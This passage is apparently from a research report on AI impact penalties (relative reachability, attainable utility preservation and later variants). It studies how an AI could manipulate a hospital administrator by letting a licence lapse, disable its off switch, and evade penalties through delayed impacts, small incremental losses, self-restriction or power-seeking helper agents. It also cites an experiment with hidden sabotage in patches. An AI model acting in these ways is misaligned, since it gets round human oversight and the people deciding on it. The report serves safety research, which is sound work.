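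Weights don't solve the problem of price, though. They multiply the loss in reachability, and without discounting, Lapse causes no loss, so its penalty stays at zero. With discounting, Freeze, Lapse and the triple-price lapse all affect the same states, so a higher weight on those states raises all three penalties in the same proportion.

Krakovna said on AXRP that she doubted a measure could be useful without some information about human preferences, either in the weights or in the description of the state. A post republished by the Future of Life Institute (2018) had already acknowledged that people may care about some effects that leave future options intact. Lapse is such an effect if the description of the state leaves out the fee.

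In practice, an AI also has to learn which states it can reach. The gridworld agents began with a reachability of zero between any two different states and raised it as they observed ways to get from one to the other. An AI that had never seen anyone reinstate a licence would treat Lapse much like Delete. Once it had seen this happen, the penalty for Lapse would shrink to 0.10, or to zero without discounting. The AI would then be less cautious about Lapse, even though the cost to the administrator hadn't changed.

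### Reachable by whom

The definition of reachability takes a maximum over the AI's policies, not the administrator's. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls such measures indexical because they compare worlds by what the agent itself can attain in each.

Suppose the AI moves the old records into an encrypted archive and keeps the only key. In this reference's illustration, the AI can restore them in one step, so the loss is 0.01 with discounting and zero without. For the administrator, this is close to Delete, because she can return to the old system only if the AI unlocks the archive. The formula counts the option as open because some policy would restore the records. But the AI's actual policy aims to go live on the new system, and the penalty doesn't require the AI to unlock the archive when she asks.

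Conversely, the measure can penalize the AI for giving the administrator control over her own fallback. If the AI hands her the key and keeps no copy, it can reach the old records only through her. The measure counts this as a loss unless the AI predicts that she would open the archive on request.

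## Attainable utility preservation: whose abilities are protected

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how well the AI could achieve a list of auxiliary goals, whereas relative reachability measures how easily it could reach states. A goal can include a price, so AUP could in principle register the 5 points that Lapse takes from the administrator, depending on which goals the designers list. With the most obvious list for the hospital, AUP penalizes Draft four times as much as Lapse.

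### The penalty and its scale

Turner and colleagues give each auxiliary goal its own reward function, Rᵢ. The matching Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), is what the AI could earn on that goal if it took action a now and then pursued that goal alone. The penalty adds up the differences from doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Because of the absolute value, a gain in ability counts as much as a loss of the same size. The sum also depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, since multiplying them all by ten makes it ten times larger. To remove this effect, Turner and colleagues divide by the AI's total ability to achieve the goals if it waits:

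SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The full reward is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward and λ is the penalty's weight, which earlier formulas called β. Turner and colleagues suggest choosing λ based on how badly misspecified the designers think the task may be.

In most of the paper's test worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the AI can't achieve anything. All the auxiliary Q-values drop to zero, so the penalty equals SCALE and the AI receives 1 − λ for finishing. With λ = 0.67 it receives 0.33, and with λ above 1 the reward is negative, so it never finishes.

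Krakovna and colleagues write both AUP and relative reachability as a weighted sum of changes in value, Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)). In relative reachability, x ranges over states and f counts only losses, while in AUP, x ranges over goals and f counts both gains and losses. Designers can make these two choices separately, for example by counting only losses in AUP.

The list doesn't need to include the correct goal, which is the one the designers would have written if they had known how. Turner and colleagues rely on abilities being correlated. Breaking a machine makes every goal that needs the machine harder to achieve, and the correct goal may well be one of them. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that when he wrote the paper he had no formal explanation for why this should work, and that he wrote his next paper, on why optimal policies tend to seek power, partly to find one.

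### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage the AI from avoiding shutdown, even though nobody minds if it gets better at the correct goal. Suppose the AI predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. It can't achieve any goal once it is off, so its abilities in the baseline are close to zero. If it hides in the factory instead, its abilities are much higher than in the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for hiding, while a penalty on all changes would be large. Turner and colleagues want an AI that accepts shutdown without trying to bring it about.

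Using the absolute value isn't enough if the comparison covers only one step. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on, and the AI has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it disables the switch now, it can get a total reward of 1/(1 − γ). If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the value of waiting is γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1. If the comparison were with being off, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. The one-step penalty is therefore small, even though the action prevents the operators from turning the AI off.

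Inaction rollouts correct this. The AI is still running at the end of the rollout in which it first disables the switch, but it is off at the end of the other rollout, so the penalty covers the whole difference between the two.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, each with one side effect for the AI to avoid. The AI could move in four directions or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for completing the task, and the researchers recorded a hidden score of −2 if it caused the side effect.

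| World | Side effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, one step ahead | AUP with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on its belt | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
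| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

By default, each AI had 30 auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. Each goal assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. The one-step version was "model-free", meaning it learned its Q-values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and couldn't simulate the future. The version with rollouts used those Q-values and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, which no AI in a hospital would have.

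The experiments tested an early form of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted all changes. By their account, AUP's better results in the table come from those two design choices. The main advantage they claimed for using goals instead of states was efficiency, because relative reachability has to compare every pair of states, while AUP needs one Q-function per goal.

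They also varied the number of goals and found that five random ones were enough. If the AI's abilities at different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of goals before one resembled "don't have side effects". Turner told AXRP that in follow-up work with larger worlds, a single goal was enough, and the AI sometimes did its original task better than an AI with no penalty.

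This is good evidence that a few goals can represent many when the damage is physical. A crate stuck in a corner affects any goal that depends on the crate's position, while a licence fee affects only goals that depend on having both the old system and the money.

### The off switch in two papers

The Correction world is the closest of the five to an overseer's refusal. The AI can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it lets itself be switched off with the task undone. Krakovna and colleagues ran the same world with their own agents, and the two sets of results overlap in part:

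| Penalty | Baseline | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, all changes | Stepwise inaction, one step ahead | Disables the switch | Not run |
| AUP, all changes | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Leaves it alone | Not run |
| AUP, all changes | Inaction | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| AUP, all changes | Starting state | Disables the switch | Leaves it alone |
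| AUP, losses only | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Disables the switch | Not run |
| AUP, losses only | Inaction | Not run | Disables the switch |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Inaction | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |
| Relative reachability, all changes | Inaction | Not run | Leaves it alone |

Both papers support the shutdown argument. With either inaction baseline, the AI disabled the switch under every penalty that counted only losses, but with the inaction baseline it left the switch alone under every penalty that counted all changes.

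Turner and colleagues found that the starting-state baseline failed unless λ was above 1, but Krakovna and colleagues found that it worked, even when it counted only losses. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that it worked because disabling the switch is irreversible. They also tuned the weight separately for each penalty, which may account for some of the difference.

The result also depends on how the researchers model an interruption. In this gridworld, the episode ends when the switch takes effect. In another, an interrupted agent stays in the episode but gets stuck, and there Krakovna and colleagues did not find the same difference between penalizing losses and penalizing all changes. They also warned that penalizing every change can hinder the AI in making changes that people want.

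In these worlds, the operators give up nothing by using the switch. The AI can resist only by disabling it, which corresponds to Delete. Neither paper tested a switch that still works but that the operators can now use only by giving up a lot, which would correspond to Lapse.

### The hospital with three goals, then four

In this reference's illustration, the hospital AI has three auxiliary goals: run the old system, run the new system, and keep the hospital's money. Each is worth 10 if the AI does nothing, so SCALE is 30.

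Lapse lowers the Q-value of the first goal to 9.5, because the AI would need a little time to reinstate the licence. It doesn't change the Q-value of the money goal. Each Q-value assumes that the AI pursues one goal and ignores the rest. The fee of 5 therefore doesn't appear under either goal, because an AI that cared only about money would never pay it, and one that cared only about the old system wouldn't mind paying it. Draft raises the Q-value of the new-system goal from 10 to 12, and AUP counts this gain in full towards the penalty. The scaled penalty is 0.5/30 for Lapse and 2/30 for Draft.

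Now add a fourth goal, which is to have the old system running and the money unspent. This goal falls from 10 to 5 under Lapse and stays at 10 under Draft. SCALE rises to 40, and the penalties become 5.5/40 for Lapse and 2/40 for Draft, so the order reverses. The next table gives all five moves, along with an honest alternative to Bundle in which the AI builds the much better system and renews the licence:

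| Move | Changes in the AI's abilities | Penalty with three goals | Penalty with four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | New system to 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Freeze | Old to 9.9, new to 11, old with money to 9 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Lapse | Old to 9.5, old with money to 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Delete | Old to 0, old with money to 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Bundle | Old to 9.5, new to 14, old with money to 5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
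| Bundle without the lapse | New system to 14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The order matters because it determines whether any weight λ can block Lapse while permitting the honest alternative, which is to win approval by building something better. Suppose the AI earns 1 when the hospital goes live, and leave aside the effects of the switchover itself, which are the same however the AI wins approval. With three goals, the penalty for Lapse outweighs the reward only when λ exceeds 60. The penalty for the honest alternative does so above 7.5, so every weight that rules out Lapse also rules out the honest alternative. With four goals, the thresholds are about 7.3 for Lapse and 10 for the honest alternative, so any weight between them blocks only Lapse.

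That range is narrow, and the gridworlds' default of 0.67 is far below it. At 0.67, the AI would keep 0.91 of its reward after Lapse even with the fourth goal in place. Turner told AXRP that he expects competition to push companies to allow their systems more impact than is safe. In the hospital, if a company reduced the weight from 8 to 7, the AI would gain from Lapse again.

Penalizing only losses would remove the penalty on Draft, but in the gridworlds, the agent penalized this way disabled its off switch. Designers might prevent this by including staying switched on as an auxiliary goal and penalizing any change in the agent's ability to achieve it, while penalizing only losses for the other auxiliary goals. Neither paper tested this combination.

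### Choosing the goals

The fourth goal works because it combines the administrator's fallback with what Lapse makes her give up. As with the proposed repair to relative reachability, the designers have to foresee each loss that an AI could attach to a refusal. If reinstating the old system took two hundred hours of nurses' time and no money, the designers would need another goal that combined the old system with the nurses' time.

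Random goals help somewhat, because a random reward function assigns rewards to whole states rather than single features. Suppose the AI's description of the hospital records only whether the old system is running and whether the money is unspent. There are four combinations, so a quarter of random goals would give the highest reward to "running and unspent". By this reference's arithmetic, the chance that no goal does so is about 24 percent with five random goals and about 0.02 percent with thirty. In a realistic description with thousands of features, a random goal would mostly depend on details that nobody cares about, and the licence would hardly affect it.

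Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, used the example of a gas to raise a similar problem. People care about its temperature and pressure, while random goals over its full state would be about the positions of molecules. Turner replied that auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task reward. For the follow-up work, he and his co-authors had a neural network compress the AI's observations into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary goal. Turner's advice is sensible for vases and crates, but in the hospital the task reward is for having a particular system live, so goals in the same format would be "the old system is live", "the billing system is live" and so on. With goals like these, the measure barely penalizes Lapse.

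Turner and colleagues make a more promising suggestion in the original paper. They imagine training an AI to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the Q-functions it learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. An AI that had once run the hospital's old system within a budget would already have a goal that combined the system with its cost. Its designers would only need to have given it ordinary work in which money mattered, without having to foresee that a licence might lapse.

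### Why the AI's abilities and not hers

All of these are still the AI's abilities. Filan objected to Turner that when a robot breaks a vase, the harm is that its owner can no longer have the vase on the table, and what the robot might have done with the vase seems irrelevant. Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities instead of the human's. Designers know what actions the robot can take, but he didn't know how to quantify what a human can do. He added that the substitution makes sense if the human can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, because this limits how much the human can lose.

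This limit protects the administrator only to the extent that she can control the AI. Like relative reachability, AUP barely penalizes the AI for locking the records in an archive and keeping the only key, whether or not she can make the AI open it. Turner agreed on the AXRP podcast that the method implicitly assumes some ability to correct the AI.

He also said that AUP doesn't supply all of that ability. He thought some versions would help with the off switch, but that AUP does little to stop an AI from manipulating people unless the manipulation is a way to gain power. An AI is called corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and he said, "I don't think you should call an AUP agent corrigible", at least if it is capable enough. An AI that wins approval through Lapse leaves the off switch alone and gains little general power, but it still gets around the administrator's judgment.

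### Ranked utilities and the working button

Later work treats AUP as one safeguard among several. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate utilities in order of priority:

1. Deference, which is +1 if the AI waits for the human's answer and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. Switch access, which is a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
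3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which is a version of the AUP penalty.
5. The ordinary task.

The fourth utility is "belief-based" because the AI may not know the true state of the world. The AI calculates how much it expects each auxiliary goal to be satisfied, given its beliefs before and after a move. The penalty is the average absolute change in these expected values.

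The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five utilities, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. One condition is α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, where the αs are the weights and B is the largest possible size of the task utility. For example, suppose B = 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 (weights chosen for this report). Acting without asking then lowers the deference term by 2 × 10 = 20. The AI could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, so it asks.

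Nayebi proves that in a one-round game an AI with such weights always waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and then does the task as well as it can. If the AI has learned the utilities imperfectly, the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the error. These proofs apply to a mathematical model, and for real language models Nayebi suggests measurable stand-ins for each utility. Nayebi notes that the stand-ins for truthfulness and impact work over about the length of a chat (some 4,000 tokens) and still need to be extended to agents that run for hours.

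After Lapse, the button still works, since the hospital doesn't move to the new system if the administrator says no. Nayebi counts a switch as working if the world ends up in a set of shutdown states when the AI waits and the human says "off", whatever the human then loses. Taken literally, the definition is even weaker, because the set includes every state that can result from the AI waiting and the human saying "off". The switch then counts as working in every possible state, and the second utility never changes. Nayebi presumably intends a narrower set, but that would still exclude only cases in which "off" doesn't switch the AI off.

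Truthfulness doesn't catch Lapse either. The AI can report accurately that the licence has run out and that reinstating it costs 5.

That leaves the AUP term, and Nayebi's proofs don't depend on which auxiliary goals it contains. If those goals include the old system and the money together, Lapse counts as a change, and the ranking makes the penalty far stronger than in the original AUP, because no amount of task reward can make up for a penalty above a set minimum. But the same rule applies to Draft. If one of the auxiliary goals is to run the new system, building a test copy is also a change, and the AI can't build it however useful it would be. Turner's weighted version at least leaves a range of weights in which the benefit of good preparation can outweigh its penalty.

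Deference may offer more protection than the AUP term. In Nayebi's multi-round version, the AI has to wait for approval before every action, so it would have to ask before cancelling the licence renewal. But it could let the licence run out while waiting for answers without taking any unapproved action.

Nayebi also proves that the human benefits on average, provided she is vigilant, meaning that she says off whenever that is the better option. In the one-round game, benefiting means that expected task utility is at least zero. After Lapse, a vigilant administrator approves because 7 is better than 5, and 7 is above zero, so the guarantee holds even though she is 3 points worse off. The many-round version uses a better comparison, between what happens and what the human would have had if the AI had been off from the start, which puts Lapse at 7 − 10 = −3. But the proof of benefit requires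 even the worst moment of a safe run to be worth at least B, the most any single step can be worth. The hospital doesn't meet that condition, because it has 7 where 10 was possible.

### Adjusting the weight as the AI works

A 2026 descendant of AUP deals with the weight, which Turner and colleagues had left for designers to set by hand. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary Q-values with scores qᵢ from any set of evaluators. Their penalty, Δ(s, a), is the sum of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, where a₀ is a cautious default action. The AI picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each action the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

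λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the designers will tolerate, and η sets how fast the weight λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes nineteen good outcomes to offset one bad one.

Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the AI always chooses the default. The second term shrinks towards zero, and the result holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It depends on two main assumptions. The default must never cause a loss, and every other action must get a different score from the default from at least one evaluator.

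The main test used 300 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each bug, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a medium one and a minimal one that served as the default. The researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security hole in the thorough patch half the time, on average. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

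| Rule for choosing the patch | Sabotaged patches deployed | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of sabotage stays close to the target, as the theory predicts, but the evaluators' contribution looks small. A system could ignore them and choose the thorough patch at random for one bug in eleven and the minimal patch for the rest. By this reference's arithmetic, it would deploy sabotage 5.0 percent of the time and fix about 13.5 percent of the bugs. The calibrated system fixed 14.3 percent, or two or three more bugs out of 300. Most of the safety came from falling back on the minimal patch often enough, not from recognizing sabotaged patches.

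The method is good at finding the right amount of caution without knowing in advance how often the agent will cheat. Overman and Bayati raised the rate of sabotage from 20 to 80 percent partway through a run. With a target of 5 percent, their system deployed sabotage 6.1 percent of the time during the 80 percent period, compared with 18.2 percent for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. With agents and evaluators from the GPT-5.4 family, the rate for the same target ranged from 7.1 percent with one evaluator to 4.7 percent with ten.

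In text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, the calibrated agent had to earn points without committing avoidable ethical violations. In one game, a target of 15 percent reduced violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no clear change in reward. In another, a target of 10 percent reduced them from 30.0 to 8.2 percent, but the average reward fell from 435 to 332. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and counted the violations, so these figures are only as reliable as its judgment of the moves available to it.

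Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a gridworld where the number of animals in the agent's way varies with the seasons. When both methods harmed animals on about 22 to 23 percent of steps, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. The fixed-weight agent stood still for long stretches in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

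They list several limits. The system needs to learn soon after each action whether it caused a loss, but in practice this information often arrives late or comes from another fallible judge. The sabotage experiment was artificial. A bound on the average rate also protects poorly against rare catastrophes, because even one may be too many.

The first of these limits matters most for agenda-forcing. After Lapse, the administrator chooses the better of her two options by approving, and the new system works. If the hospital records a loss only when she rejects a proposal or complains about the result, it records none here, and λ falls by 0.015. An AI that used Lapse regularly would gradually reduce its penalty. To prevent this, the hospital would have to measure the loss against the 10 she had before the preparation.

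The evaluators can score anything, so one could directly estimate what the administrator would have left if she refused. With this reference's numbers, that evaluator's score would fall by 5 for Lapse and stay the same for Draft. Without such an evaluator, the others might score whether the records are intact and the old system is recoverable, and give Lapse the same scores as doing nothing. The penalty for Lapse would then be zero, so no value of λ would prevent Lapse.

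## Defaults, small steps and helper agents: satisfying the penalty without its purpose

Even if designers choose the right auxiliary goals, an AI can lower the value of refusing while its penalty stays close to zero. It can let the damage happen by doing nothing, spread it over many small actions, or leave it to a second machine. How well each method works depends on the baseline. The evidence comes mostly from reasoning about toy worlds, not from experiments with trained agents.

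### Doing nothing at the right moment

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an AI that does nothing gets no penalty whatever happens next, because the measure compares a state with itself. This is reasonable only if nobody depends on the AI.

In this reference's illustration, a hospital AI takes over licence renewals from a clerk at step 0 and then does nothing. The next renewal is due at step 12, so the licence runs out, with the same result as if the AI had cancelled the renewal.

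The measure can register this only at step 0, and only with a rollout. It then compares a future in which the AI takes over renewals and stops acting with one in which the clerk keeps the job. The two futures don't differ until step 12, so a nine-step rollout like the one in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds ends before the lapse. Krakovna and colleagues use rollouts with no fixed end, but a loss that begins n steps ahead counts only γⁿ as much. With γ = 0.99, the measure counts 89 percent of the loss if the AI takes over 12 steps before the renewal, 5 percent if it takes over 300 steps before, and almost none if it takes over early enough.

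A longer rollout helps, but it penalizes the AI for taking over renewals, not for letting the licence lapse. At step 0, an AI that takes over renewals and then makes them faithfully gets the same penalty as one that lets the licence run out. At step 12, AUP penalizes renewing the licence more than letting it lapse. With the four auxiliary goals used earlier for the hospital, doing nothing leaves the AI's abilities at 9.5 for running the old system, 5 for running it with the money unspent, and 10 for each of the other two. Renewing the licence raises the first two to 10. AUP counts gains in ability toward the penalty, so, leaving aside the ordinary renewal fee, the scaled penalty is 5.5/34.5, or 0.16, for renewing and zero for letting the licence lapse.

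Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering at any point, the car crashes. Because the default outcome is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A reply in the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that rollouts can also make the measure penalize the agent each time it turns the wheel to stay on the road.

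A bad default can hide smaller losses in the hospital too. Suppose the AI renews the licence, but on restrictive terms that make refusing worth 6. This is 1 more than if the licence had lapsed, so a penalty on losses does not apply. But it is 4 less than the 10 the administrator had before, and she now approves the new system.

One remedy is a better default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, but they expect such defaults to be hard to define without reference to the task. For the hospital, the equivalent would be for the AI to keep doing every job it has taken on. Failing to renew the licence would then depart from the default, and the measure could penalize it. But the designers would have to say which jobs count and what doing them properly involves. They could instead train a simple policy on ordinary operations and use that as the default, but this would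 protect the licence only if the policy had learned to renew licences.

The inaction baseline handles the takeover better. If the AI had never acted, the clerk would still be renewing the licence, so the measure detects the lapse from step 12 onwards. This works only if the AI took over the job after the baseline began. If the hospital gave the AI the job on installation and reassigned the clerk, an AI idle from the first day would also have let the licence run out, so the measure shows no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein's version, in which nobody ever switches the AI on, could still detect the loss if its model of the hospital includes the clerk who would have stayed.

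An AI can also exploit the fact that the measure only covers effects up to a fixed date. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner first proposed AUP, the measure simulates the AI doing nothing for the rest of its plan after each action. One of the gridworlds requires the agent to reach a goal without running over a dog. The AUP agent waited until near the end of its plan before entering the dog's path, because entering earlier and then stopping would have incurred a penalty. This is encouraging for the hospital, since taking over renewals would also do damage if the AI stopped halfway.

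But the agent in that post plans within fixed periods called epochs, and Turner lists "impact shunting", or delaying an impact until after the epoch ends, among the ways to game the penalty. He also notes that the penalty covers less of the long term as an epoch nears its end. If each epoch were a calendar year, for example, the AI could use December to take over a renewal due in January.

### Losses too small to notice

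Suppose instead that the AI lowers the value of refusing by one point a month. It lets a support contract end, then retires a spare server, drops a training course, and removes a link to the billing system. After four months, refusing is worth 6, and the administrator approves the new system, which is worth 7. A rule that blocks any single action that lowers the value of refusing by more than 2 points would have allowed all four steps.

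Adding up the penalties deals with the simplest version of this. *Towards a New Impact Measure* subtracts the total penalty for all the actions in a plan, and the triangle inequality guarantees that dividing a plan into smaller steps can't reduce the total. If v₀ is the AI's ability to achieve some goal at the start and v₁, v₂ and so on are its abilities after each step, then

|v₀ − v₁| + |v₁ − v₂| + … + |vₙ₋₁ − vₙ| ≥ |v₀ − vₙ|

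If those monthly losses each also lower one of the AI's auxiliary goals by 1, they add up to 4, the same as a single loss of 4. The total can also be larger than the overall change, since a fall of 1 followed by a rise of 1 adds up to 2 even though the goal ends where it started. The penalty therefore depends on how designers divide behaviour into actions, and an AI that acts by single keystrokes receives at least as large a penalty as one that does the same work in whole errands. Turner left open whether a good measure should avoid this dependence.

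The total also has to include penalties for what the AI has already done. Turner noticed that his formula used penalties only to compare future plans, so the AI started every new plan from zero. In his example, pressing a button brings some expected utility and a penalty. The agent would never plan to press it more than five times, but if the presses kept failing to produce the utility, it would go on pressing indefinitely, because each new plan would again allow five. He fixed this by adding past penalties to any plan that involves acting. The hospital AI would then start the fourth month with three penalty points. The total still resets with each epoch, so an AI that spread the losses over four epochs would never have more than one point.

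Even a complete record works only if the rewards don't grow along with the penalties. Turner's 2018 version caps the task's utility, so a plan isn't worth carrying out once its total penalty exceeds the cap. If an AI instead earns a separate reward for every small action, with no cap on the total, it has a reason to continue as long as each reward exceeds its penalty.

The scaling in Turner and colleagues' 2019 version weakens the guarantee in another way. It divides each penalty by the AI's current ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, so the same gain adds a smaller penalty as the AI becomes more able. By this report's own calculation, a single jump in ability from 10 to 1,000 adds a penalty of 990/10 = 99, while the same increase in very small steps adds only about ln(1,000/10), or 4.6. Splitting up a loss raises the penalty instead. Starting from 10, four losses of 1 add 0.48, while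 a single loss of 4 adds 0.40. An AI can therefore reduce its penalty by gaining power gradually, but not by wearing down the old system gradually. The 2018 version avoids the shrinking penalty on gains by dividing by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and always using the smallest value calculated so far.

The inaction baseline makes this addition unnecessary. After four months, a single comparison between the actual hospital and one in which the AI never acted shows the whole loss of 4.

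### Restricting what it could have done

AUP and relative reachability both depend on what the AI could do if it tried, and an AI can change this without changing what it intends to do.

A gridworld by Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact proposal, shows how. A robot earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is worth p for standing on a red button, which plays no part in the robot's own reward. The robot starts seven moves from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves and passes within three moves of the red one, so the robot's ability to reach the red button rises from pγ⁷ to pγ³ and then falls back. The total penalty is 2p(γ³ − γ⁷). A detour of 46 moves keeps the robot further from the red button, but its penalty is 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

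Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next n turns, and that doing so takes no time. It can't reach the red button until the block ends, so it incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³), then walks the direct route without further penalties. By this reference's calculation, with γ = 0.9, p = 1 and n = 31, the penalties are 0.50 for the direct route, 0.87 for the detour and 0.45 for the direct route with the block. The robot reaches the blue button just as quickly with the block, which only rules out moves it wasn't going to make.

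An agent that gains by restricting its own later choices is time-inconsistent. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, considers two possible causes: the stepwise baseline resets at every step, and the penalty is calculated as if the AI could switch to the best policy for an auxiliary goal. He concludes that the second is responsible. Without it, the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the current state and perhaps the previous one, and an agent maximizing such a reward has no reason to limit its future actions. Changing the baseline alone therefore doesn't remove the problem.

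Armstrong adds the caveat that a designer can describe the block either as a smaller set of actions or as a new state of the world in which moving south has the same effect as some other action. Under the second description, the robot is formally time-consistent, but it still puts itself in that state for the same reason.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that if the unit of impact stays constant, the AI's expected value for a plan doesn't change as it carries the plan out. Armstrong's robot is compatible with this consistency theorem, because it decides at the start to block itself and never has reason to change its mind. Turner also wanted the AI to have no incentive to get around the penalty, which the theorem doesn't establish.

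In the hospital example, the obvious version of this trick incurs as large a penalty as Delete. The AI would give up its own access to the old system, so that later damage to the system no longer changed what the AI could do. With the four auxiliary goals, this lowers both goals that involve the old system from 10 to 0, for a penalty of 0.50. Restricting itself is more useful to an AI for hiding a gain in power than for hiding a loss.

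### A helper that can teleport

In Armstrong's subagent argument, also from 2020, the original AI builds a helper to do the work and itself stays weak and harmless by its own impact measure.

In one of his toy worlds, the reward comes from a robot standing on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares. A robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To prevent this, the designers add a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting, and they make reaching it the auxiliary goal. The AI's score on this goal depends on its distance from the nearest glowing square. In this setup, a large enough penalty stops the AI from ever gaining the power to teleport. The AI instead zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a glowing square.

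Then Armstrong gives the AI the parts for a second robot. The AI can assemble them without changing its distance from a glowing square, so its own ability to reach the red button stays the same and building the helper incurs no penalty. The AI then does nothing forever, which is also unpenalized under the stepwise baseline. The helper walks to a glowing square, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button.

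The penalty stays at zero because AUP measures how well the AI itself could reach the red button if it adopted that goal. A helper that is about to teleport doesn't change this unless the AI can give it orders. If the helper would press the red button on the AI's orders, the AI's ability would rise and AUP would penalize the increase. The AI therefore has to give up some control over the helper.

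In a more complex environment, a new helper robot would usually help or hinder the AI, and the AI has to cancel out that effect. Armstrong's solution is to program the helper to watch what the AI does. If the AI starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the helper assists or obstructs it just enough to keep its success at the baseline level, or takes itself apart. Otherwise, the helper is free to pursue the task. Because the AI never pursues the auxiliary goal, the helper's programmed response affects only the penalty calculation.

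With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, a helper defeats every kind of impact measure, according to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. In a world without chance, an AI that does nothing is always in the state that doing nothing would have produced. With the inaction baseline, the result depends on what the penalty counts. The post's example of a measure that holds up is "twenty billion questions", an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein's paper that compares the expected values of a huge number of facts about the world. Such a measure registers a change whichever machine caused it. Armstrong's results for the different combinations are as follows:

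| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the state of the world | A helper defeats it | It holds |
| Losses in the AI's own abilities | A helper defeats it | It holds |
| Gains in the AI's own abilities | A helper defeats it | A helper mostly defeats it |

With the inaction baseline, the penalty still stops the helper from pressing the red button, because the AI would then score on the auxiliary goal just by waiting. But the helper can acquire the power to press it, so the penalty now restricts only the use of that power. Armstrong concludes that this damages AUP more than relative reachability, since AUP was meant to limit power.

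The result for losses is less reassuring for the administrator than it looks. In this reference's illustration, the AI builds a helper and puts it in charge of licences. The helper lets the licence lapse but would reinstate it immediately, out of its own budget, if the AI told it to, which the AI never does. The AI could still have the old system running with the hospital's money unspent, so relative reachability and AUP both register at most a tiny loss. As with the locked archive, the administrator can't use this option herself, so refusing is worth 5 to her.

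### What the replies repair

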